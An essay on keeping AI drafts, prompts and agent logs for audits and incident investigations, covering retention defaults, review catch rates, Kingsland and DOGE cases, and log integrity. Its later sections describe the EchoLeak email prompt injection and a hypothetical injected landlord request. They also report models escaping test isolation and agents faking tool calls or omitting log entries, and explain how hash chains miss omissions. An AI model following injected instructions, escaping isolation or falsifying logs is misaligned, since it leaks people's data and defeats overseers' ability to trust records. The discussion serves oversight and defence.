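# Should Intermediate AI Drafts Be Kept as Records for Later Oversight?

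## What an AI-assisted decision leaves behind

An intermediate AI draft is a version of a text that an AI system writes before the final document. Somebody may reject it, rewrite it or build on it. Assistants in Word, Gmail and similar programs now write letters and reports on request. Besides drafts, each task leaves prompts (the instructions a person typed), source files, edits and logs. Together, these are the task's working materials. The lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) observed in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* that many organisations have not had time to work out what happens to them.

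An auditor may later want these materials to see how far a person relied on the model, and a court may want them as evidence. The people whose details appear in them may prefer to have them deleted. Archives law, court procedure and data protection law all affect whether to keep the materials, and their requirements can conflict.

### A refused benefit

Suppose a caseworker in a city benefits office has to refuse an application for rent support. The household earns $2,650 a month, and the limit for a household of its size is $2,400. The caseworker uploads the application form to an AI model and asks for a refusal letter. The first draft gives the limit as $2,100. It also sounds cold, so the caseworker sends a second prompt asking for a kinder tone. The second draft is warmer but still has the wrong limit. The caseworker now notices the error, rewrites the paragraph containing it by hand and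 sends the letter.

The letter the applicant receives is correct, but it doesn't show that a model wrote most of it or that the limit was wrong until the last few minutes. Only the other items might show that.

| Item | Where it may sit | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts | The provider's server, under a work or personal account; in some products, the employer's own mail system | The caseworker deleting the chat, or a timer that the provider or employer has set |
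| Uploaded application form | With the chat, or in a separate file library; the original stays in the city's case system | Its own timer or a separate deletion |
| First draft | The chat history | The same events that remove the prompts |
| Second draft | The chat history, the clipboard, and the document into which the caseworker pasted it | For the clipboard, the next copy command; for the document, the caseworker's edit, unless the program saves earlier versions |
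| Edit to one paragraph | Tracked changes or version history, if the word processor has them switched on | Accepting the changes, or saving a clean copy and discarding the old file |
| Log entry | The employer's audit log or the provider's monitoring log | The log's own timer |
| Final letter | The city's records system, and the applicant's home | The city's rules on destroying case files |

What remains depends mostly on the tool. If the caseworker used Microsoft 365 Copilot on a work account, Microsoft copies the prompts and responses into a hidden folder in the caseworker's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. Closing the chat window does not delete them. If the caseworker deletes the chat before the employer's retention period ends, the messages move to a second hidden folder and stay searchable until it does. Even under a policy of deleting messages after one day, the text can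 take 16 days to disappear.

Copilot also produces an audit log, which records the time, the user and the program but omits the prompt and the response, as the Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) explained in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*. Another Microsoft employee, answering a question from Gudapati (2025) in *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy?*, said these entries last 180 days by default. A city that had only the log could prove that the caseworker used Copilot in Word that morning but could not find out what income limit the draft gave.

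In Google's products, the record an AI-assisted letter leaves depends on which feature the caseworker uses. Google (2026) announced in June that employers could set retention rules for Gemini app chats through Vault, its tool for keeping and searching company data. These rules do not cover "Help me write", the drafting button in Docs and Gmail, whose exchanges Google does not retain in the same way. The Gemini side panel in those programs has a separate history, and administrators can have its conversations deleted after 90, 540 or 1,080 days without activity, or never, according to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*.

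A personal account is the hardest case for the employer. If the caseworker drafted the letter in a private ChatGPT or Claude account and pasted it across, the city has the pasted text and nothing earlier. The rest sits with the provider, and the caseworker can delete it at will. This is one reason why the law firm K&L Gates, in K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026), advises organisations to find out which tools their staff use informally as well as which ones they have approved. ("ESI" is lawyers' shorthand for electronically stored information.)

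### How long providers keep chats by default

Some consumer products keep a chat until the user deletes it (OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*). Others delete it automatically after a set period (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*). For business products, the employer often sets the retention period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* give the defaults that apply if the employer doesn't set one. The periods below are those in force in late 2026.

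| Product | Default for an ordinary chat | Common variation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Stays until the user deletes it; OpenAI then purges it within 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Stays until the user deletes it; Anthropic then purges it within 30 days | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Gemini app, personal account | Google deletes it after 18 months | Temporary chats, or history switched off: 72 hours |
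| Microsoft Copilot, older personal app | Microsoft keeps the history for 18 months | The user can delete sooner |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | The customer sets the period, according to OpenAI | Some unsaved files in Enterprise: 48 hours |
| Claude for Work | Stays until the user deletes it; Anthropic then purges it within 30 days | Incognito chats: 30 days |
| Gemini app, work account | Google deletes it after 18 months | Administrators can choose 3 or 36 months, or switch history off |
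| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The employer's policy sets the period, according to Microsoft | Legal holds suspend deletion |
| Claude API | Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days | Longer or shorter by agreement |
| OpenAI API | OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Some features store data until the customer deletes it |

An API lets an organisation's own software call a model, so the last two rows would apply if the city had built letter-writing into its benefits system. Microsoft released a new version of its personal Copilot app on August 18, 2026. On that version's activity-history page, Microsoft explains how to delete chats but gives no fixed period for keeping them.

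Some material is kept longer than usual, and some is deleted sooner. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Files can be kept for longer or shorter periods than the conversations they belong to. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete a separately saved file, while an unsaved upload in an Enterprise workspace can expire after 48 hours. The application form in the example might be gone from the provider's system two days after the letter went out, while both drafts remained.

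Business customers can also ask for zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs. OpenAI grants it only to approved customers, and some API features still store data when the setting is on.

These periods are unrelated to the deadline for challenging a benefits decision. If the applicant appealed after ten weeks, the provider's copy of an API exchange would normally be gone, but a chat in the caseworker's personal ChatGPT account would remain unless the caseworker had deleted it. An employer that has never decided how long to keep drafts has in effect accepted the product's default period.

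### Five terms from records and evidence law

A *record* is information that a law or policy requires an organisation to manage, and to destroy only under set rules. The refusal letter is plainly a record. US federal agencies follow the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), whose *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* makes the status of the drafts depend largely on how staff used them.

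A *retention schedule* is an approved list of how long an organisation must keep each kind of record and when it may destroy it. The city's schedule might, for instance, require it to keep refusal letters for six years.

If the applicant sued, the city could have to hand over the prompts and drafts during *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give relevant material to the other.

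A *litigation hold* is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter in a current or expected lawsuit. It overrides the retention schedule. K&L Gates points out that telling staff not to delete their chats may not be enough, because the software may keep deleting them automatically. According to davidrobbins, a hold on the caseworker's mailbox in Microsoft's system does not cover Copilot Pages, the editable documents that Copilot creates, because they are stored elsewhere.

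*Spoliation* is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve, and courts can penalise it.

### Whether, how long and for whom

Arguments about AI drafts tend to merge the questions of whether to keep the material, for how long, and who may read it. In existing products, the answer to one does not always determine the others. When an employer has placed a Vault hold on Gemini chats, deleting a conversation only hides it from the user, and Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* confirms that administrators can still search and export it. In ChatGPT Business, by contrast, each user's chats stay in that user's own history, colleagues do not automatically see them, and the workspace has no data export, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. A city using that product could truthfully say that the drafts still existed,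 but its auditor might have to ask the caseworker to share them.

Tighter limits on who can read drafts may also make it more acceptable to keep them longer. The caseworker and the applicant may be less troubled by seven years in a sealed archive that two auditors can open than by 90 days in a folder that every manager can browse. Someone who objects to keeping drafts may object only to who can read them or how long they are kept, and a narrower rule on either might meet the objection.

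On the first question, whether to keep the material at all, there are three main positions.

The argument for keeping everything by default is that nobody in the benefits office knows, when a refusal letter goes out, whether it will lead to an appeal or an inquiry. Ramsden and Loring note that an organisation may later need to establish what the model generated, what information it drew on, who reviewed the result and what followed. It cannot do so from material it never kept. Drafts may also show reasoning that the final document leaves out. But keeping everything creates a large store of personal data and half-formed text, all of which could be stolen and much of which could be subject to legal discovery. Because of these risks, Ramsden and Loring stop short of recommending that everything be kept.

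The second position is to keep only what influenced the decision. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* gives the clearest official statement of this position, as advice to Australian government agencies. Under this advice, agencies should keep AI output that contributed significantly to the final record or is evidence of the decision, if it concerns a significant, sensitive or high-risk matter or staff relied on it in deciding. They may normally destroy minor drafts on routine, low-risk matters that involve no decision, including text that staff left out or altered before use. They can also destroy most prompts. But an agency that keeps a major draft may need to keep the prompts too, and if it cannot capture prompts it has judged necessary, it should consider whether AI is suitable for the task.

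Under that test, the city should probably keep the second draft, since it supplied most of the words in a letter refusing someone money. The first draft and the wrong income limit are harder to classify. The caseworker removed the wrong limit, so it had no effect on the letter, but an auditor checking whether the model misstates limits would want that figure more than anything else in the file. The rule also requires someone to judge influence, probably the caseworker, who would do so minutes after sending the letter and with no reason to expect a dispute.

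The third position, deleting by default, treats working materials much as offices have long treated rough notes. The organisation discards drafts once the final document exists, unless a specific law or a litigation hold requires it to keep them. Supporters can point to the volume of text that these tools generate and to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. K&L Gates accept part of the argument. They say that exploratory prompts and drafts that inform no business decision may not warrant retention, but that output staff rely on in making decisions may count as a business record. Ramsden and Loring also consider non-retention legitimate if the organisation can explain it as a deliberate choice or a routine deletion under an established schedule. A city that met that condition could defend the missing drafts in the benefits case.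 It could also search its filed letters for any sent with a limit of $2,100, though it could not find out how often the model had drafted that figure and a caseworker had corrected it before the letter went out.

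## What auditors learn by comparing drafts with final documents

In the benefits office, an auditor can't tell from the filed letters how often staff catch the model's mistakes, because a corrected letter reads the same as one whose draft was right.

An error reaches a final document in one of two ways. Either the draft contained it and the reviewer missed it, or a person added it while editing. As an equation:

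errors in final documents = errors in drafts × (1 − share caught) + errors people added

Suppose an audit of 1,000 refusal letters finds 30 errors, all of which were already in the AI drafts. Reviewers caught 30 errors (50%) if the drafts contained 60, but only 3 (9%) if they contained 33. The final letters are equally good in either case, so an auditor needs the drafts to tell whether their accuracy is due more to the reviewers or to the model.

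The share of errors that staff catch matters most when the model changes. If a new version added 100 errors to every 1,000 drafts and staff kept catching the same share, an office that catches half would send out 50 more errors, while one that catches 9% would send out 91 more.

Error totals alone can still mislead an auditor who has the drafts. If reviewers removed 40 of 60 errors and introduced ten of their own, the letters would again contain 30. The auditor has to compare each letter with its draft to notice the errors that reviewers introduced.

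| Errors in 1,000 drafts | Errors reviewers removed | Errors people added | Errors in the letters | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50% |
| 33 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 9% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 67% |

The auditor also needs source documents to check the drafts against. The city's published table would be enough to check the income limit, but the auditor can catch a misstated salary only by comparing the draft with the application form.

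What an auditor finds also depends on which draft is compared with the letter. The caseworker corrected the limit by hand, so the second draft and the letter differ. If the caseworker had instead given the model the right figure in a third prompt, the model would probably have produced a correct third draft, and the letter might have matched it word for word. An auditor who compared only that draft with the letter would find no edits and conclude that the caseworker had done nothing. The evidence that the caseworker caught the error would be in the third prompt and the second draft.

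### How people edit flawed drafts

Much of the research on this comes from medicine, where doctors increasingly answer patients' online messages by editing AI-drafted replies. Biro and colleagues simulated this task in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They recruited 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics of a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

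On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the problem, so one unusually obscure mistake doesn't explain the average. If benefits staff caught errors at the same rate, 30 errors in the letters would imply about 45 in the drafts.

The figure may not apply directly elsewhere, because the sample was small, the doctors worked in one hospital system and no real patient was waiting for an answer. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, and staff might read less closely in an office where the model rarely errs. Real consequences might also make them more careful.

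The doctors' opinions of the drafts are nearly as useful to an auditor as their edits. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate, so an auditor who had only interviewed them would have been reassured.

In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reported in July 2026 on a larger Dartmouth University study of draft quality. The researchers built a tool that measures how closely an AI reply matches what a doctor would write, and applied it to 146,000 real conversations between more than 10,000 patients and their primary-care doctors. The AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. They often created more editing work than they saved. These findings are evidence about the errors in drafts, which are one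 part of the equation above. They don't show what share of those errors doctors catch, because the study did not test doctors on drafts with known errors.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used the drafts fairly rarely, and nearly every draft they used needed edits before it was sent. This is compatible with the simulation, because a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its opening without correcting a factual error. An office in which staff edit almost every draft may therefore still catch few errors.

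### Kingsland's ordinances

Outside experiments, auditors and reporters seldom see both the drafts and the final text. One exception is Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when the article appeared in November, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent the entire history of a free ChatGPT account, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

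The best-documented case is an ordinance on data centres. Spell had heard that a data centre might come to Kingsland, which had no building standards for them, and found rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta. On December 23, 2025, he gave those rules to ChatGPT and asked for a new ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in less than a minute, then wrote and edited most of the document, including the preamble, the limits on noise and water use, and the rules for testing generators. The council passed it 3-0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it.

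The ordinance allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet only in light and "heavy industrial" zones. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which retells Hsieh's findings, points out that Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone. The ordinance also let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water.

A careful reader could have found the missing zone without the chats, by checking the final ordinance against the city code. The chats show how the error could have got into law, since a model adapted another county's proposal and nobody later removed the reference. An auditor would have to compare the source file with the first draft to settle whether the phrase came from DeKalb's rules or from ChatGPT. The council also could not have learned from the final ordinance that the DeKalb text it was based on was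 only a proposal. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that DeKalb's own commissioners unanimously rejected data centre regulations in June 2026.

The more serious problem was that Kingsland had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April, Spell learned about the missing hearing at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

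That prompt is the most quoted line in the export, and no final document would have preserved it. It is evidence that Spell was worried about the city's legal position that day. It is weaker evidence that he thought the city had broken the law, since someone who thought it hadn't might also want to avoid an email that read like a confession. Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

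Opposition to Tovey's plan grew. The commander of the nearby naval submarine base asked the city to delay, citing water supplies and the electricity grid, and Tovey withdrew the application on May 4, according to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026). The city then announced that the ordinance needed more work. In a public notice, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reported that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

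Local critics had found the procedural problem without seeing any prompts, and the city had admitted it more than six months before Hsieh's article, so the chat logs should not get the credit for that outcome.

Other Kingsland texts are more informative about the quality of review. When Spell was working on an ordinance about backflow, the reverse flow that can contaminate a water supply, ChatGPT offered to expand the draft, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged. It included a $25 annual registration fee that, according to the city's water superintendent, should have been a one-time charge. The comparison shows that at least this one error was already in the package that came out of the chats and survived every later check.

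Spell also had ChatGPT write an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt. The council passed it four days later, changing only the contact details. Some ChatGPT sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. When asked about this, Spell told Hsieh that people review every ordinance, and that if ChatGPT produces something that needs no editing, the city will use it as written. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) treats the three-minute sessions as a sign that oversight failed.

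That goes further than the evidence, because an auditor can't tell from the length of a chat how long anyone spent reading the text afterwards, on paper or in a meeting. For the anti-discrimination policy, Spell's account is consistent with the absence of edits if the draft was sound. The two are harder to reconcile for the backflow fee, because any review that took place missed the mistake. Nobody has gone through all the drafts and counted the errors, so the export can't show what share of errors the city caught.

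Kingsland's export is also unusual because so much of it bears on legislation. Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. Most of what they received was mundane, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets and summarise meeting notes. Many used it to adjust the tone of emails, and one employee in Everett wanted a letter in the mayor's voice to sound less aggressive. An auditor with a complete archive would have to read through many such exchanges to find the drafts that affected a decision.

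### The Veterans Affairs prompts

In Kingsland, Hsieh had the drafts and the laws that resulted from them. An earlier investigation of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had good evidence of what a model was told and what it produced, but much less of what people did next.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, wrote a program that used AI models to sort the contracts, labeling those the department could cancel "munchable". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the prompts and published an analysis of both that year.

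The prompts explain mistakes that would otherwise be hard to understand. The program marked one contract for cancellation that was for internet service, which a hospital system needs. ProPublica, quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*, attributes the mistake to Lavingia's unclear and conflicting instructions. He told the model to cancel anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", but neither he nor the model had the knowledge to say what that covered. The prompt's opening lines, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, did exempt electronic medical records and healthcare computer systems that directly support patients. Read with the prompt, the error looks more like the result of a badly defined category than a judgment that internet access was wasteful, which a reader of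 the list alone might have assumed.

The model also misread contracts. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's report as republished in Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error Prone AI Program*.

Lavingia conceded that there were mistakes, and told ProPublica that he would never recommend running the code and simply following its output. He also said that no contract ended "without human review". By his account, he put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees, and others made the decisions. In Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the department's press secretary also said that employees carried out multiple reviews before any cancellation. But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't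 see who made the final decisions.

The reporters could work out from the code what kinds of contracts the program flagged, and they used public contracting websites to check which ones the department had cancelled. They still had to ask Lavingia how officials had used the list and who was responsible for the decisions, according to the journalists' network GIJN. ProPublica could therefore establish that the model's list was full of errors, but not what share of them reviewers caught. Measuring that share would have required a record of the decision on each flagged contract, including who made it and preferably why.

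### What edits can and can't prove

Spell's defence, that a good draft needs no editing, applies to any office with a reasonably accurate model. The drafts of the 1,000 letters held 60 errors. If no draft had more than one, a perfect reviewer who changed nothing unnecessarily would leave 940 drafts untouched, or 94%, while someone who approved everything unread would leave 100%. An auditor can therefore learn little about a reviewer from a high rate of unedited drafts. The auditor has to find the 60 flawed drafts first, because the perfect reviewer would have corrected all of them and the other person none.

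Even there, auditors need to use some judgement. A reviewer may have noticed a small slip and left it because it made no difference to the applicant. It is reasonable to count a missed income limit as a failure of review, but less reasonable to count a missing comma as one.

The amount of editing is also a poor guide. Researchers often measure it by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. In the benefits letter, correcting $2,100 to $2,400 changes a single digit. The earlier request for a kinder tone may have changed half the words, but it left the wrong limit in place. Judged by edit distance, that cosmetic revision looks like a much more thorough review than the correction. An auditor would do better to look at changes to figures, names, dates and legal grounds, and to ignore most of the rest.

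Staff may also adapt to the measurement. The AI Governance Institute advises organisations to require at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI-drafted document. A busy caseworker can meet that requirement by changing "do not" to "don't". If managers then report the proportion of edited letters as evidence of oversight, the number will rise whether or not anyone reads more carefully. A measure based on errors is harder to game, because the reviewer has to find the mistake to get credit.

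But an audit needs a fair number of errors to measure how well staff catch them, and a good model makes few. Suppose the office with 33 errors per 1,000 drafts kept the drafts for a random sample of 100 letters. The sample would contain about three errors, so the measured catch rate would be 33% if staff had caught one and zero if they had caught none. An organisation that wants to measure how well review works therefore has to keep many more drafts than it would need for spot checks, or focus on the kinds of letters where the model makes the most errors.

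Another option is to use Biro and colleagues' method of planting known errors in some drafts and stopping any that staff miss before they go out. This would produce a catch rate without storing any real applicant's draft, which is a serious argument against keeping every draft for audits. The test would cover only the mistakes its designers thought to plant, and staff who suspected a test might read more carefully than usual. An applicant also couldn't use it to find out whether anyone had checked a particular letter sent last year.

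## How saved prompts and logs help explain an AI failure

Catch rates measure how an office performs over hundreds of letters, but after one serious failure, people want to know what caused it. The cause is harder to find when the failure involves an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as opening files, searching databases and sending emails.

Suppose the benefits office gives an agent the whole job of refusing an application. The agent reads the case file, looks up the income limit, writes the letter and emails it after a caseworker approves. In one case, it also emails the letter to the applicant's landlord, with the household's payslips attached.

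The sent email proves that the payslips leaked, but it fits at least three explanations. The software supplier may have instructed the agent to copy in everyone named in the file. The landlord may have written "please send me all correspondence about this tenancy" in an earlier email, which the agent treated as an instruction. Or the agent may have mistaken the landlord's address for the applicant's. The city can't choose a fix until it knows which of these happened, since rewriting the supplier's instructions wouldn't solve a problem caused by a landlord's email.

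*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks investigators to consider the same kinds of cause. *System factors* are flaws in how developers trained or built the agent, including its standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools or information. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. This last term refers to visible flaws in what the agent did and does not assume the agent has a human-like mind. One incident can have several causes. For example, if the landlord's line led to the leak, the supplier's software also failed to stop it.

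### Retracing the agent's steps

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to trace what the agent did, from its instructions to the sent email. The table lists the evidence that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, as it applies to the payslips. It also includes fields from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to list what a report of an attack on an agent should contain.

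| Stage | Log entries needed | What stays unknown without them |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions, the caseworker's prompt, and any request from another agent | Whether somebody told the agent to copy in the landlord |
| Material read | The text or exact version of every file, email and search result, and anything the agent retrieved from memory | Whether the landlord's email prompted the copy |
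| Output at each step | Every plan and draft, reasoning text where available, and the results of any filters | When the landlord first appeared among the recipients |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, the details the agent gave it, its response, any errors, and the account used | Whether the agent chose the landlord's address or the address book supplied it |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the recipients and attachments they approved | Whether the caseworker agreed to send payslips to the landlord |
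| Versions and settings | The model and software versions, and a log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |

The caseworker's prompt is only part of the agent's instructions. Developers usually add a *system prompt*, text that the model receives with every request. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Saved copies of the users' prompts alone would not have explained the replies.

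The material the agent read is probably the easiest evidence to lose. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running, so they want organisations to store as much of the model's input as possible. For a file with a version number, logging that number is enough, but the log needs a full copy of any source without versions and any memory the agent can overwrite. An attacker may also plant false instructions in an agent's memory gradually, and the EU's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs could run out before anybody notices.

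Researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it in 2025. Public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why the model followed the hidden commands. Ezell and colleagues point out that it may have failed to tell them from the user's requests, or may have identified them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning text to determine which happened, and Microsoft's change logs to judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

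With the output of every step, the investigator can look for the step where the landlord first appears. If the address joins the list of recipients just after the agent opened the landlord's email, that email is the most likely source. If the landlord is already in a plan that the agent wrote before opening any files, the instructions are the more likely cause. Ezell and colleagues judge that outputs and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, while a user's prompt or a web page can help identify only contextual ones. An organisation that can't keep everything should therefore be reluctant to discard the step-by-step outputs.

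The city must also be able to find the part of the log that relates to the letter. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose that each finished piece of work carry references to the agent sessions that contributed to it. They work for the software company JFrog and mainly have program code in mind, but the idea suits case files too. Without such references, the city might have a complete log of the morning's work but no quick way to find the few minutes the agent spent on this household.

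Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and they want the exact details of each call recorded. In the payslip case, the call to the email program would include the recipients and attachments, and the address book's response would show whether it had listed the landlord under the applicant's name. Some logs hold such details in a form that is hard to interpret later. For example, the log of an agent working in a web browser may record only a click on a certain area of a page, but the investigator needs to know that the button there was marked "approve".

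An entry reading "approved, 10:04" has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether the caseworker's screen displayed the landlord's address and the payslips or only the text of the letter. The investigator may also have to look outside the activity log to learn why the screen showed what it did. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping records of safeguards, design changes and approval procedures alongside the technical logs. For example, if the city had removed the list of recipients to simplify the approval screen, the evidence would be in meeting minutes.

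### Why rerunning the model is a poor substitute

Sometimes no log exists, perhaps because the provider stored nothing under a zero data retention agreement and the city kept no copy. The obvious fallback is to give the model the same task again and watch what it does.

A failure may not recur when investigators repeat the task. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for safety, describes the models behind agents as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different results. Suppose the agent copies in the landlord in 2% of runs. The probability of seeing no leak would be about 67% (0.98²⁰) after 20 runs and 13% after 100. Investigators could easily conclude that the agent was safe and blame the caseworker.

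The model may also have changed since the failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. An investigator who repeated one of that week's chats on a different version could get a much less flattering reply. Kainan and Hershman's log format has one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that answered, because a general product name can cover several dated versions. Both fields are optional, so a log could follow the format without identifying which model to rerun.

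If the provider has withdrawn the model version, outsiders may be unable to run it. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the same version in the same software environment. Investigators would also need the original settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, and the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices.

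Investigators need the original context to explain a failure, even if they have a perfect copy of the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When the agent has made too many requests, the order system temporarily blocks more, and the agent gives generic advice. Someone who reran the conversation the next day would find the order system working and get a good answer. They would need the error message saved from the original run to explain the bad answer.

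Reruns are more useful for testing an explanation that investigators have already drawn from the log. With the exact case file, they could run the agent 1,000 times with the landlord's line in the email and 1,000 times without it. If the agent leaked the payslips 20 times with the line and never without it, that would be strong evidence that the line can cause the leak. They would still need the log to establish that the agent had read that email on the morning in question.

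### When a log can be trusted

The agent, or the company running it, usually writes the log. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may change its logs to hide what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to be isolated from the internet during a security test got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators therefore have good reason to check an agent's transcript against records that the tools kept.

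Many systems protect logs with *chained hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and changing even one character produces a different code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Calculated from | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
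| 1 | 10:02 Read case file | Entry 1 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 10:03 Wrote letter giving the limit as $2,100 | Entry 2 and 7f3a | b91c |
| 3 | 10:05 Emailed letter to applicant | Entry 3 and b91c | 22e8 |

Suppose somebody later changes $2,100 in entry 2 to the correct $2,400. Anyone who recalculates the entry's code will get a different one, say 5d07 instead of b91c. If the forger replaces b91c with 5d07, entry 3 no longer fits, because the software calculated its code from b91c. The forger could then recalculate entry 3's code as well. To catch that, somebody outside the office must already have a copy of the original last code, 22e8. They would also need that copy to notice if the forger deleted entry 3, because the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

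Now suppose the agent emailed the landlord at 10:04 but didn't log it. Nobody has altered the three existing entries, so all their codes are correct and the last one matches the outsider's copy. Checking the chain would not reveal that an entry is missing.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a test of this weakness in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Zhao concludes that some claims about an agent need a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes.

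Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. An auditor can't check that as it stands, because the claim doesn't specify a period or define approval. For Zhao, a claim is auditable only if it fixes four things before anybody looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
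- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The firm then claims only that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must give permission before the email is sent, and the permission must identify the recipient and the attachment. To check the claim, the auditor compares three logs: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of permissions, and the log of deliveries from the mail gateway, which all external email passes through.

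| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The recipient and attachment match in all three logs, and a person gave permission first | Met the policy |
| tx-23, to a press address | A user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no matching permission | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log has no reference to a permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
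| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry for it and the server has no matching permission | Undecidable, since a person may have used the account |

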